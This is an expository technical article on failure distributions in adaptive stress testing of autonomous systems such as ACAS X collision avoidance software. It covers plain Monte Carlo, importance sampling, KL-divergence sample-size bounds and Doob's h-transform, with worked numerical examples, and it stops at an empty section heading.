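# Input distributions conditioned on failure in adaptive stress testing of autonomous systems

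## Testing autonomous systems in simulation when failures are rare

Engineers test autonomous systems such as driverless cars, drones and aircraft collision avoidance software in simulation before anyone relies on them. The simulator supplies inputs the system cannot control, such as sensor noise, gusts of wind and the actions of other drivers or pilots. Each run draws these inputs at random, and the engineer checks whether it ended in a failure. The *failure distribution* is the probability distribution of the inputs given that the run ends in a failure. An engineer who knew this distribution could identify the kinds of failure that exist and how often each occurs relative to the others. It is also the best distribution to draw test inputs from for estimating how often the system fails.

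Nobody can write down the failure distribution of a realistic system, so testers approximate it. *Adaptive stress testing* (AST), which dates from 2015, searches for the single most likely failure, the distribution's peak. Other methods try to reproduce the whole distribution. Testers need these methods because a good system fails so rarely that random inputs hardly ever cause a failure.

### An aircraft encounter as a random experiment

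ACAS X is collision avoidance software that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace an older system, TCAS. It monitors the traffic around an aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested a prototype in simulated encounters. Two aircraft, both carrying the software, start on courses likely to bring them close together. Their starting positions and the pilots' intentions come from a statistical model of US airspace fitted to radar data. Every second, the model draws at random how each pilot intends to accelerate, climb or descend, and turn. When the software first issues an instruction, the simulated pilot continues as intended for five seconds and then obeys. The sensors have no noise, and the aircraft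 move by fixed equations.

The *system under test* is the collision avoidance software. Lee and colleagues had it only as a compiled program, a *black box* whose inputs and outputs they could see without seeing how it worked. A *disturbance* is the random input of one time step, in this case both pilots' commands during one second. All the disturbances of a run, in order, form the *input sequence* x. With two pilots, three commands each and at most 50 steps, x holds up to 300 numbers. The *original distribution* p(x) assigns each input sequence its probability density under the engineer's model of operation. The assurance company DNV notes in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* (2026) that an estimate from simulation holds only if the simulator resembles the real system and the assumed distribution suits the conditions of use.

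The *failure event* F is a near mid-air collision, defined in aviation as two aircraft being closer than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. We can treat F as a set of input sequences, with every x either in the set or not, only if all the randomness in a run enters through the disturbances. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) make this assumption explicitly in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, where they hold the system and its environment fixed so that the disturbances determine the outcome. Lee and colleagues satisfy it through the seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator. If every random draw in the simulator comes from that generator, the same seeds reproduce the same run. If the simulator had another source of randomness, the same input sequence could lead to failure in one run and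 not in the next, and F would not be a well-defined set of input sequences.

The model also draws the starting positions at random. An AST search then holds them fixed, so it covers one encounter at a time, but a study of overall risk has to let them vary. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015), a review for engineers, does this by appending uncertain starting values and model parameters to x, which leaves the mathematics unchanged.

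A search for failures goes much faster if it can use how close each safe run came to failing. For two aircraft, the usual *distance to failure* is the miss distance, the straight-line distance between them at their closest. If engineers have written the safety requirement in a formal language, software can compute a similar number called *robustness*, which is positive when the run satisfies the requirement and negative when it violates it. Corso and colleagues warn that robustness can be hard to optimise, because it is not smooth and because variables with large numerical values tend to dominate it. The miss distance is good enough to guide a search, but it cannot replace the definition of F. Two aircraft 450 feet apart at the same altitude count as a near collision, while two aircraft 150 feet apart, one directly above the other, do not.

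### What plain sampling costs

The *failure probability* μ is the chance that an input sequence from the original distribution lands in F. The obvious way to estimate it is to draw N sequences, run them all and count the failures:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{x_i \in F\}, \qquad x_i \sim p(x).$$

The indicator 1{·} equals 1 if the run failed and 0 if it did not. This is the Monte Carlo estimate. It is correct on average, and its variance is μ(1 − μ)/N, as for any set of independent yes-or-no trials. Dividing the standard deviation by μ gives the relative error:

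$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{N\mu}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N\mu}}.$$

The precision of the estimate depends on the expected number of failures, Nμ, where N is the number of runs and μ is the failure probability. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. Owen (2018) calculates in *Monte Carlo* that a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ would therefore require about 10¹¹ runs. At one second per run, a single processor would take about 3,200 years.

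Plain sampling works well at higher failure rates. Lee and colleagues report an evaluation of ACAS X on 5,956,128 encounters from the radar-based model, with a probability of near mid-air collision of 1.744 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter. The rate is this high partly because the model starts the aircraft on conflicting courses. If the encounters were plain samples, they would have included about 1,040 near collisions, enough to estimate the probability with a relative error of roughly 3%. If the failure probability μ had been 10⁻⁹, the same number of runs would have had a 0.6% chance of producing at least one failure.

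Beck and Zuev point out that the accuracy of plain sampling does not depend on how many numbers x contains or on the shape of F, which may be scattered or even fractal. More elaborate methods lack this advantage. When a tester can run enough simulations, plain sampling is a natural check on their results.

Many test campaigns end with no failures, which limits how large the failure probability μ is likely to be but does not prove that the system is safe. All N runs pass with probability (1 − μ)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound on μ is the value at which this probability is 5%, since any larger μ would make it lower still. That value is approximately −ln(0.05)/N, or about 3/N, a result known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule, for N above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.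 A Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior on μ gives almost the same bound.

By the rule of three, a million clean runs are consistent with a failure probability as high as 3 × 10⁻⁶, and supporting a claim of 10⁻⁹ takes three billion clean runs. Corso and colleagues illustrate the zero-failure case with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages of random quantities that is extremely loose for rare events. From a million clean runs, it gives an upper bound of about 1.4 × 10⁻³, more than 400 times the bound from the rule of three.

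Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, used the New York taxi fleet as a benchmark, with one crash causing death or serious injury per 134 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 400 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate of such crashes is no higher. Koopman and Wagner call test lengths of this kind optimistic because such estimates assume that the test miles represent real use and that faults occur independently.

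### Drawing from a different distribution

*Importance sampling* reduces the cost by drawing inputs from a substitute distribution, the *proposal* q(x), under which failures are common, and then correcting for the substitution. It rests on an identity. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) inside the integral for μ changes nothing:

$$\mu = \int \mathbf{1}\{x \in F\}\, p(x)\, dx = \int \mathbf{1}\{x \in F\}\, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, q(x)\, dx.$$

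The right-hand side is an average over draws from q, which suggests the estimator

$$\hat{\mu}_q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{x_i \in F\}\, \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \sim q(x).$$

Each failure now counts as its weight p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose a near collision happens exactly when one pilot dives during one particular second, and the original distribution p produces this dive once in 10,000 runs. A proposal q that produces the dive in half of all runs, and changes nothing else, gives each failure a weight of (1/10,000)/(1/2), or 1/5,000. Since half the runs fail, the estimate averages 1/10,000, which is the true failure probability. It reaches a 10% error after 100 runs, while plain sampling would need a million.

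The method is valid only if the proposal q(x) can produce every possible failure, meaning that q(x) is positive wherever p(x) is positive and x leads to failure. Otherwise, the estimator converges to the probability of only the failures that q(x) covers, which is too low, and the tester cannot tell from the samples that any are missing. This is a problem when testing a black box, because the tester does not know in advance where all the failures are.

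Even a proposal that meets the condition can perform badly. Owen gives the example of a software project with ten tasks of random duration, planned to take 15 days, and estimates the chance that it takes more than 70. His first proposal made every task four times as long on average. One of the 10,000 draws carried 43% of the total weight, and the whole sample was worth about five equally weighted draws. Lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path, those whose delay holds up the whole project, worked far better. With 200,000 draws, it gave a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of about 1%, and its variance was about 1,200 times smaller than that of plain sampling. Owen chose those tasks using knowledge of the project's structure, which a tester with a black-box system lacks.

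A common safeguard is to make the original distribution p(x) a share α of the proposal, which keeps every weight at or below 1/α and gives every possible failure nonzero density. A sample of practical size may still miss a rare kind of failure. The best proposal is the failure distribution p(x | F), which gives every draw the same weight, but computing its density requires already knowing μ.

### One failure, the likeliest failure, or all of them

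Corso and colleagues separate three tasks in simulation testing. *Falsification* means finding any x in F. Most-likely failure analysis, the task of AST, means finding the x in F with the largest p(x). The third task is estimating μ, for which a tester would ideally sample the failure distribution, drawing failures of every kind in proportion to their likelihood.

Falsification is easy to set up because it needs no probability model, but its results can be hard to use. Lee and colleagues observe that in some domains failures can almost always be reached. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the test vehicle's lane so late that no driving software could avoid the crash. Falsification programs also tend to search for the lowest robustness, so they favour the worst violation over the most plausible one. Maximising p(x) addresses both problems.

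Finding the most likely failure does not show how the total failure probability divides among different kinds of failure. Suppose a system has one failing input sequence with probability 10⁻⁶ and a thousand others, all variations of a second kind of failure, with probability 10⁻⁸ each. The first sequence is the most likely failure, but the others add up to 10⁻⁵, so ten out of every eleven failures in operation would be of the second kind. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) similarly contrasts methods that concentrate on a single failure mode with those that approximate the distribution over failures, and notes that efficient estimation often requires a proposal distribution with several peaks. One good example may be enough for an engineer who wants a bug to fix, but a regulator deciding whether the system is safe enough needs the total failure probability,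 μ.

The survey sorts the available algorithms into four families, which differ in what they require of the simulator:

- Black-box optimisation needs only a safety score for each complete run, but it has to search the space of whole input sequences, which grows exponentially with their length.
- Path planning builds a sequence piece by piece and reuses the pieces, for which it usually has to replay a run exactly or restart the simulator from a chosen state.
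- Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, copes with long runs and leftover randomness, at the price of many simulations and sometimes temperamental training.
- Importance sampling is the family for estimating μ, and it needs many examples of failure before it can build a good proposal, so the other three can serve as its suppliers.

Unlike these methods, formal verification can use a mathematical model of a system to prove that the system has no failures, but it is hard to apply to systems as large as ACAS X.

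AST came out of work on that software. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) presented it in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* at an avionics conference that September, while the FAA was still developing ACAS X. Earlier analysts of TCAS had systematically varied a few parameters of head-on encounters, which can find near collisions but makes it hard to estimate how likely they are. Others had sampled a statistical model of the airspace, and nearly all their runs were uneventful flights. In AST, a reinforcement learning program controls the random seeds and is rewarded for reaching a failure through likely disturbances. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, describe the sequence of disturbances it looks for as the mode of the failure distribution, where p(x | F) peaks,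 and use what the program has learned as a starting point for sampling the rest of the distribution.

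## The distribution of inputs given failure and its link to the failure probability

The failure distribution follows from the original density p(x), the set F of failing inputs and the failure probability μ. Lipkis and Agogino (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, derive it from Bayes' theorem:

$$p(x \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid x)\, p(x)}{P(F)} = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{x \in F\}\, p(x)}{\mu}.$$

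The indicator appears because the input sequence x determines the outcome of its run, so the probability of failure given x is 1 if x is in F and 0 otherwise.

Conditioning on failure removes every safe input. The failing inputs have a total probability of μ, so dividing each one's probability by μ brings the total back to 1. This multiplies every failing input's probability by the same factor, 1/μ, so a failure that was a hundred times as likely as another stays a hundred times as likely. In the earlier example of one likely failing sequence and a thousand rarer ones, μ is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, so the factor is about 91,000. The likeliest sequence accounts for 9.1% of failures and each of the others for 0.091%.

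The numerator of the formula is easy to compute, because one simulation shows whether x is in F and the engineer's model supplies p(x). Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, write the denominator, μ, as an integral of p over all failing runs, and consider exact computation intractable for realistic systems. But μ cancels from the ratio of p(x | F) for two failures, so a tester can compare them without computing it. This is why AST can look for the peak of p(x | F) without knowing μ.

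Conditioning on failure preserves the relative likelihoods of whole failing sequences, but it can greatly change the distribution of the individual disturbances within them. Suppose two gusts push a drone sideways, each an independent standard normal number, and the drone fails if they add up to more than 4.24. The failure probability is 0.00135. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the mean and covariance of normal inputs that cross a flat boundary like this one. Among the failures, each gust averages 2.3 instead of 0, and the correlation between the two is −0.87, since a mild first gust leads to failure only if the second is strong. A proposal distribution that strengthens both gusts but draws them independently does not reproduce this correlation. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic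 Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) proves that a tester can still generate such failures one time step at a time, given the probability of failure from every state.

### Why the failure distribution is the best proposal

Importance sampling averages the terms W = 1{x ∈ F} p(x)/q(x) over draws from the proposal q. Each term has mean μ, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}_q(W) = \int_F \frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)}\,dx - \mu^2 = \int \frac{\big(\mathbf{1}\{x \in F\}\,p(x) - \mu\, q(x)\big)^2}{q(x)}\,dx.$$

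The variance of the estimate from N runs is this number divided by N. The second expression, which appears in *Importance sampling*, a lecture chapter from the University of Arizona, follows from the first by expanding the square. The expansion gives the integral of p²/q over F, −2μ² from the cross term, and +μ² from the last term.

An integral of squares is zero only if the squared quantity is zero everywhere. That requires q(x) = 1{x ∈ F} p(x)/μ, which is the failure distribution. Substituting it into W shows what happens to a single draw:

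$$W = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)/\mu} = \mu.$$

Every run fails and contributes exactly μ, so one run would give the exact answer. Llorente and Martino (2025) reach the same conclusion through Jensen's inequality in *Optimality in importance sampling*. The mean of W² is at least the square of the mean of W, with equality only if W is constant.

Dividing the variance by μ² gives the relative variance per run, V:

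$$V = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_q(W)}{\mu^2} = \int \frac{\big(p(x \mid F) - q(x)\big)^2}{q(x)}\,dx.$$

The relative error after N runs is √(V/N). The integral is the chi-squared divergence between p(x | F) and q. Because q is in the denominator, the integral grows most where the proposal puts too little density on inputs that cause failures. Putting too much density somewhere wastes runs but increases the error less.

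Delecki and colleagues note that the variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions. We can see why in a simplified case where the numbers in x are independent under both p(x | F) and q. Then 1 + V is a product with one factor for each number. If a small mismatch makes every factor 1.05, then 1 + V is 1.05³⁰⁰, or about 2 million, for 300 numbers, the size of the largest ACAS X input sequences.

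The failure distribution is ideal only for estimating μ. Llorente and Martino point out that each integral has its own optimal proposal. An engineer estimating the average impact speed per run, counting safe runs as zero, should draw failing inputs in proportion to p(x) times the impact speed, which favours violent crashes over more common mild ones.

### The ideal proposal requires the answer

To use p(x | F) as a proposal, the tester has to calculate the weight p(x)/p(x | F) of each draw. This weight equals μ, the failure probability the tester is trying to estimate. The Arizona chapter concludes that this ideal proposal is unattainable but still useful as a target. The tester should look for a density nearly proportional to the product 1{x ∈ F} p(x), since anyone with the simulator can evaluate that product.

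Finding such a density poses a further difficulty, which Delecki and colleagues call a "chicken-and-egg problem." Fitting a proposal to the failure distribution requires an average over that distribution, so the tester needs typical failures before having the proposal meant to produce them. Methods that fit proposals therefore have to start from a rough approximation and improve it.

The dependence also runs the other way. Rearranging Bayes' theorem at any failing input x₀ gives

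$$\mu = \frac{p(x_0)}{p(x_0 \mid F)}.$$

If we could evaluate the normalised failure density at a single known failure, we could calculate μ directly. In the example with 1,001 failing sequences, suppose we knew that the most likely one accounts for 9.1% of the total failure probability. Its probability under the model is 10⁻⁶, so μ is 10⁻⁶/0.091, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Importance sampling amounts to repeating this calculation with an approximate density q(x) in place of p(x | F). Each failing draw from q gives the value p(x)/q(x), and each safe draw gives 0. Where q is 20% higher than p(x | F), the value is one sixth below the failure probability. These errors cancel on average over draws from q, provided that q is positive everywhere in F.

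### A normal input that fails above 3

Let the input x be a standard normal variable, and let the system fail when x exceeds 3. Then the failure probability μ is 0.00135, and the scaling factor 1/μ is about 741. At x = 3, the original density is 0.00443 and the failure density is 3.28. At x = 4, they are 0.000134 and 0.099. Both densities fall by a factor of 33 between the two points. Most failures lie close to the threshold, with 83% of them between 3 and 3.5 and an average of 3.28.

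For plain sampling, V = (1 − μ)/μ, or about 740. A relative error of 10% requires V/N = 0.01, so the tester needs about 74,000 runs.

Now move the centre of the distribution to the boundary by using the proposal N(3, 1), the normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1. The weight of a draw is exp(4.5 − 3x), and the integral for the variance has an exact solution:

$$V = \frac{e^{9}\,P(Z > 6)}{\mu^2} - 1 \approx 3.4,$$

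where Z is standard normal. About 340 runs are now enough. Some of the remaining variance comes from the half of the draws that are still safe, which would make V equal to 1 even if all the failures had equal weights. The rest comes from uneven weights. A draw at 3 counts as 8.2 times μ, while a draw at 4 counts as 0.41 times μ.

Moving the proposal further, to N(6, 1), makes 99.87% of runs fail but raises V to 266. Most draws land near 6, where the original density is very low, and only about 0.5% land between 3 and 3.5, where most of the failure probability lies. So a method that produces failures in almost every run may still estimate μ poorly, because most of those failures may be unlikely under the original distribution.

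The Arizona chapter estimates a similar probability, that a standard normal number is at least 4, but its proposal is an exponential distribution that starts at the boundary, so every draw is a failure. For a boundary at 3, an exponential distribution with rate 3 falls off almost as fast as p(x), and V drops to 0.024. Three runs would then give an error below 10%.

| Proposal | Share of runs that fail | Relative variance per run, V | Runs for a 10% error |
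|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1), plain sampling | 0.135% | 740 | 74,000 |
| N(6, 1) | 99.87% | 266 | 26,600 |
| N(3, 1) | 50% | 3.4 | 340 |
| Exponential from 3, rate 3 | 100% | 0.024 | 3 |
| Failure distribution | 100% | 0 | 1 |

A tester can design the exponential proposal without knowing μ, but needs to know where the failures begin, and this is unknown when the system is a black box.

### The failure probability as a distance between distributions

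The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is another measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is the average, over draws from one distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. From the failure distribution to the original one, this ratio is 1/μ at every failing input, so the average is simple:

$$D\big(p(\cdot \mid F)\,\|\,p\big) = \int p(x \mid F)\,\ln\frac{p(x \mid F)}{p(x)}\,dx = \ln\frac{1}{\mu}.$$

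The divergence is 6.6 in the normal example and 20.7 for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹. Each tenfold drop in μ adds 2.3. For a given μ, the number of dimensions and the shape of F don't affect the divergence or the accuracy of plain sampling. Swapping the two distributions makes the divergence infinite, because the original distribution includes safe inputs, which have zero density under the failure distribution.

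Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that importance sampling needs roughly exp(L) runs, where L is the KL divergence from the failure distribution to the proposal. For plain sampling, the proposal is p itself, so L = ln(1/μ) and the required number of runs is about 1/μ, which matches the familiar result.

The precise statement has two halves. Let R(x) = p(x | F)/q(x), and draw x from the failure distribution. With N = exp(L + t) runs, for t ≥ 0, the average size of the relative error is at most

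$$e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P\big(\ln R(x) > L + t/2\big)}.$$

With only N = exp(L − t) runs, the chance that the estimate reaches a share 1 − δ of the true value is at most

$$e^{-t/2} + \frac{P\big(\ln R(x) \le L - t/2\big)}{1-\delta}.$$

The probabilities in these bounds measure how much ln R varies from one failure to another. When it varies little, the threshold at exp(L) is sharp on a logarithmic scale. In plain sampling R is always 1/μ, so both probabilities are zero. With 100/μ runs, the first bound is then 0.32, but the actual average error is about 0.08. With 1/(100μ) runs, the second bound puts the chance of an estimate near the truth at no more than 10%. The actual chance is about 1%, because the estimate is zero unless a failure occurs. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they wanted to locate the threshold and did not try to get the best error bounds.

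In the normal example, exp(L) is 3.5 for the proposal N(3, 1) and 136 for N(6, 1), while 1 + V is 4.4 and 267, respectively. By Jensen's inequality, exp(L) never exceeds 1 + V, but it can be far smaller. In a coin-tossing example from Chatterjee and Diaconis, we want averages for 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, but we draw our samples from a fair coin. By their formula, this requires about 10¹⁶ samples, to within a factor of several hundred, while a calculation based on the variance gives about 3 × 10²¹.

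*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that a sample much larger than 1 + V guarantees accuracy for bounded quantities. But the variance V can be infinite even when the KL divergence is small. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, notes that the mean squared error is also infinite in this case, though the average absolute error may be moderate.

This happens in the normal example with the normal proposal that is closest to the failure distribution in KL divergence. It has the same mean and variance as the failures, 3.28 and 0.07. Its exp(L) is only 1.4, yet V is infinite, because the density of such a narrow normal distribution falls much faster than that of the failures. About 0.25% of failures lie beyond 4.5, but only about two in a million draws from the proposal do, and the weights of these rare draws are so large that they make the variance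 infinite. An estimate from a thousand draws will usually miss them and come out about 0.25% too low, a negligible error.

Beh and colleagues find that, as the boundary moves outwards and μ goes to zero, the divergence L for this proposal tends to ½ ln(2π/e), or about 0.42. The number of runs needed for a consistent estimate therefore no longer grows with 1/μ. This depends on knowing the direction in which failures lie, because L goes to infinity if the proposal stays misaligned with it. Beh and colleagues leave open whether failure regions of other shapes allow the same improvement. They also conjecture that, when there are enough runs for both methods to work, plain sampling may converge faster because its weights have no heavy tail.

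Their main theorem states that the estimate converges to μ in relative terms if and only if the ratio R(x), for x drawn from the failure distribution, becomes negligible compared with N. This means that no typical failure can have a weight large enough to dominate the sum. They also show that the expected number of failures in the sample must grow without limit, but that this is not sufficient. In the special case of plain sampling, a large expected number of failures does guarantee a good estimate, because all failures have the same weight.

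A tester cannot rely on the sample to reveal a bad proposal. The usual estimate of the variance uses the same weights as the estimate of μ, so if the sample has missed the inputs with large weights, both estimates will be too small. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against trusting the variance estimate for this reason, as does the Arizona chapter.

### Drawing failures, evaluating their density and estimating μ

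Three tasks are easy to confuse because p(x | F) and μ are closely connected: drawing inputs from the failure distribution, evaluating its density at a given input, and estimating the failure probability. A method can do one of these without doing the others.

A tester can sample from p(x | F) without knowing μ. One way is to run plain simulations and keep the inputs that lead to failure, which are exact draws from the failure distribution. This takes 1/μ runs per failure on average, or 741 in the normal example and a billion when μ is 10⁻⁹. Markov chain methods, which move from one failure to another, can require fewer runs. They do not need μ either, because they use only ratios of densities, in which μ cancels.

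But as Lipkis and Agogino point out, such draws alone do not determine μ. If a second operating environment made every failing input ten times less likely and safe inputs correspondingly more likely, the failure distribution would be the same, so the draws would look the same, but the failure probability would be ten times lower. With plain simulation, the tester can also count the safe runs and so estimate μ, but a Markov chain that visits only failures provides no such count.

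To get from draws to μ, the tester has to use the values of p(x) as well. One method is *reverse importance sampling*, which Llorente and Martino describe. Choose a density h(x) that integrates to 1 and is zero outside F, and average h(x)/p(x) over draws from the failure distribution:

$$\int_F \frac{h(x)}{p(x)}\,\frac{p(x)}{\mu}\,dx = \frac{1}{\mu}\int_F h(x)\,dx = \frac{1}{\mu}.$$

In the normal example, h could be uniform between 3 and 3.5. The estimate of 1/μ then has a relative variance of about 0.5 per draw, so 50 draws give a 10% error. This works because we know that every point in the interval is a failure. For a black-box system with 300 input numbers, finding a region that certainly lies inside F is much harder. The best choice of h is again p(x | F), which the tester cannot evaluate without μ.

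Evaluating the unnormalised density at an input x takes only one simulation and one calculation of p(x). The normalised density is as hard to obtain as μ, because once we have one failing input, the normalised density there gives μ, and vice versa. Even if we can evaluate the density at any input, we may not know where it is large. A program could compute 1{x ∈ F} p(x) correctly for millions of inputs and return zero every time because none of them cause a failure.

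μ can be estimated without knowing much about which inputs cause failures. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes symbolic methods that analyse the possible paths through a program and can compute its exact failure probability if the paths are simple enough. Likewise, an operator whose records show one failure per 10,000 flights knows μ fairly well but may not know which combinations of wind and sensor noise caused the failures.

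The difference matters most when a sampler has found only one of several kinds of failure. Its draws can have the correct relative likelihoods within that kind, but if h is also restricted to that kind, the reverse importance sampling estimate of μ omits the others.

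## Generating failures one time step at a time

The longest ACAS X input sequences hold 300 numbers, and fitting a distribution to that many numbers at once is very hard. But a simulation runs step by step, so a tester can see what the earlier disturbances have done before drawing the next one. In the earlier example, a drone fails when two gusts add up to more than 4.24. Once the first gust g has struck, the second must exceed 4.24 − g, so the tester can draw it from the part of the normal distribution above that value. This reproduces the negative correlation between the gusts, provided that the first gust also comes from the right distribution. To draw from that distribution, the tester has to know how likely a failure is for each value of g.

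### The rule for one step

Let the *state* s contain everything about the system and its surroundings that affects what happens next. Let v(s) be the probability that a run now in state s will end in failure if the remaining disturbances come from the original distribution. Corso and colleagues, in their work on decomposing traffic scenes, define it by a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

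$$v(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a failure} \\ 0 & \text{if the run has ended safely in } s \\ \sum_{x_t} p(x_t \mid s)\, v(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here x_t is the disturbance at time step t, p(x_t | s) is its original probability in state s, and s′ is the state it leads to. For continuous disturbances, the sum becomes an integral. The failure probability μ is v(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state.

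To generate failures, the tester draws each disturbance from

$$\pi(x_t \mid s) = \frac{p(x_t \mid s)\, v(s')}{v(s)}.$$

This rule is Bayes' theorem applied to one disturbance. A disturbance that doubles the probability of failure becomes twice as likely as before, and one that rules out failure gets probability zero. The probabilities add up to 1 because, by the Bellman equation, v(s) is the sum of the numerators.

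Corso and colleagues prove that runs generated this way follow the failure distribution exactly. Take any input sequence x = (x₁, …, x_N) that leads the simulation through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. Its probability under the rule is the product of the step probabilities:

$$q(x) = p(x_1 \mid s_0)\,\frac{v(s_1)}{v(s_0)} \;\cdot\; p(x_2 \mid s_1)\,\frac{v(s_2)}{v(s_1)} \;\cdots\; p(x_N \mid s_{N-1})\,\frac{v(s_N)}{v(s_{N-1})} = \frac{v(s_N)}{v(s_0)}\, p(x).$$

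The original step probabilities multiply to p(x). Each intermediate value of v appears once in a numerator and once in the next denominator, so these values cancel and only the first and last remain. Since v(s_N) is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 if it ends safely, q(x) is p(x)/μ for failures and 0 otherwise, which is the definition of p(x | F). The rule never divides by zero, because it never enters a state from which failure is impossible.

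For ACAS X, the tester would need a distribution over only six numbers at a time, but would need it for every state.

### Three steps and two gusts

Suppose a flight lasts three steps, a gust strikes with probability 0.1 at each step, and the drone fails at the second gust. The state is the number of steps left and the number of gusts so far. Working backwards from the end gives v for each state, and the rule then gives the new probability of a gust.

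| Steps left | Gusts so far | Failure probability v(s) | Gust probability under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.526 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.679 |

With two steps left and one gust already past, the drone fails unless both steps are calm, so v = 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. With two steps left and no gust yet, it fails only if both steps have gusts, so v = 0.1² = 0.01. At the start, v = 0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.028, which is μ. The rule therefore raises the probability of a gust at the first step from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.19/0.028, or 0.679.

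Three sequences lead to failure. Gusts at steps one and two have an original probability of 0.01, which is 0.357 of μ. Gusts at steps one and three have an original probability of 0.009, or 0.321 of μ, and so do gusts at steps two and three. The rule produces the same shares, generating the first sequence with probability 0.679 × 0.526 = 0.357, the second with probability 0.679 × 0.474 = 0.321, and the third whenever the first step is calm, which happens with probability 0.321. Every run fails and has an importance weight of 0.028, so one run gives the exact failure probability. Plain sampling would need about 3,500 runs for a 10% error.

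### Doob's h-transform

Probabilists call this construction *Doob's h-transform*, with h in place of v. According to *Nonequilibrium Markov processes conditioned on large deviations* (2014), Joseph Doob was the first to study how to condition a Markov process, a random process whose future depends only on its present state. He began with a Wiener process, the continuous counterpart of a random walk, and required it to leave the interval from 0 to ℓ at the upper end. Without this condition, a process at height y leaves at the upper end with probability y/ℓ. Conditioning adds an upward drift of 1/y, which is strongest near 0, where the process is most likely to leave at the lower end. The transform leaves the amplitude of the noise unchanged, as *Rare events of small-noise Doob conditioned processes* (2026) notes.

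Coghi and Garrahan (2025), in *Self-interacting processes via Doob conditioning*, derive the version for discrete time steps, with the same backward equation and telescoping product. The transformed process produces the same distribution of runs as simulating the original process and discarding runs that miss the condition, but every run it produces meets the condition. The appendix to *Variational approach to rare event simulation using least-squares regression* (2019) connects this to importance sampling, where the transformed process is the zero-variance proposal.

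The transform also applies to quantities other than failure probabilities. As *Sampling rare trajectories using stochastic bridges* (2021) explains, h can be any positive function whose value in each state equals its average one step later. The values assigned at the end of the run determine which runs become more likely under the new process. If the final value is the impact speed for a crash and zero for a safe run, the transform gives the ideal proposal for estimating average impact speed.

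### What the rule requires

The state must be Markov, meaning that it contains everything from the past that still matters, and the tester must be able to see it. In the gust example, the state must include whether a gust came earlier as well as the current weather, because both affect the outcome. Coghi and Garrahan treat the general case, in which the condition depends on a run's history, by adding a running record of that history to the state. A tester who could see the time step but not the gust count would have to use the same gust probability at a given step whether or not a gust had already come. With a probability of 0.679 at every step, 24% of the runs end safely and the rest have uneven weights, so reaching a 10% error takes 67 runs instead of one.

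This requirement can be hard to meet when the system is a black box. In the ACAS X simulations, the pilot obeys the first instruction after five seconds, so the state has to include the time since that instruction, along with whatever the software stores in memory. A tester who has only a compiled program may not be able to read that memory. The tester could instead use the list of all disturbances so far as the state, since it determines everything else when the starting conditions are fixed. But with seven possible disturbances per step, there are about 8 × 10¹⁶ possible lists after 20 steps.

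The proof also assumes that the state and the disturbance together determine the next state. Suppose the second gust ends the flight but destroys the drone only half the time, depending on a coin toss inside the simulator that the tester cannot control. The failure probability falls to 0.014. At best, the step rule produces the second gust in every run, and half the runs still end safely. Each failure then counts as 0.028, twice the true probability, and reducing the error to 10% takes 100 runs. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* also assumes determinism and acknowledges that this may not hold in general.

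Random starting states need separate treatment because the h-transform determines how conditioned paths evolve but not where they begin, as *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) points out. Suppose one flight in ten starts with a gust already counted against the drone. These flights fail with probability 0.271, compared with 0.028 for the others, so they account for 52% of failures. To reproduce the failure distribution, the tester has to draw each starting state with probability proportional to its original probability times v(s₀).

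The hardest part of using the exact rule is finding v. Estimating the failure probability μ requires v only at the starting state, but the rule requires it at every state a run might reach, so the rule doesn't make μ easier to estimate. Its practical value depends on how well it works with an approximate v.

### Using a rough estimate of v

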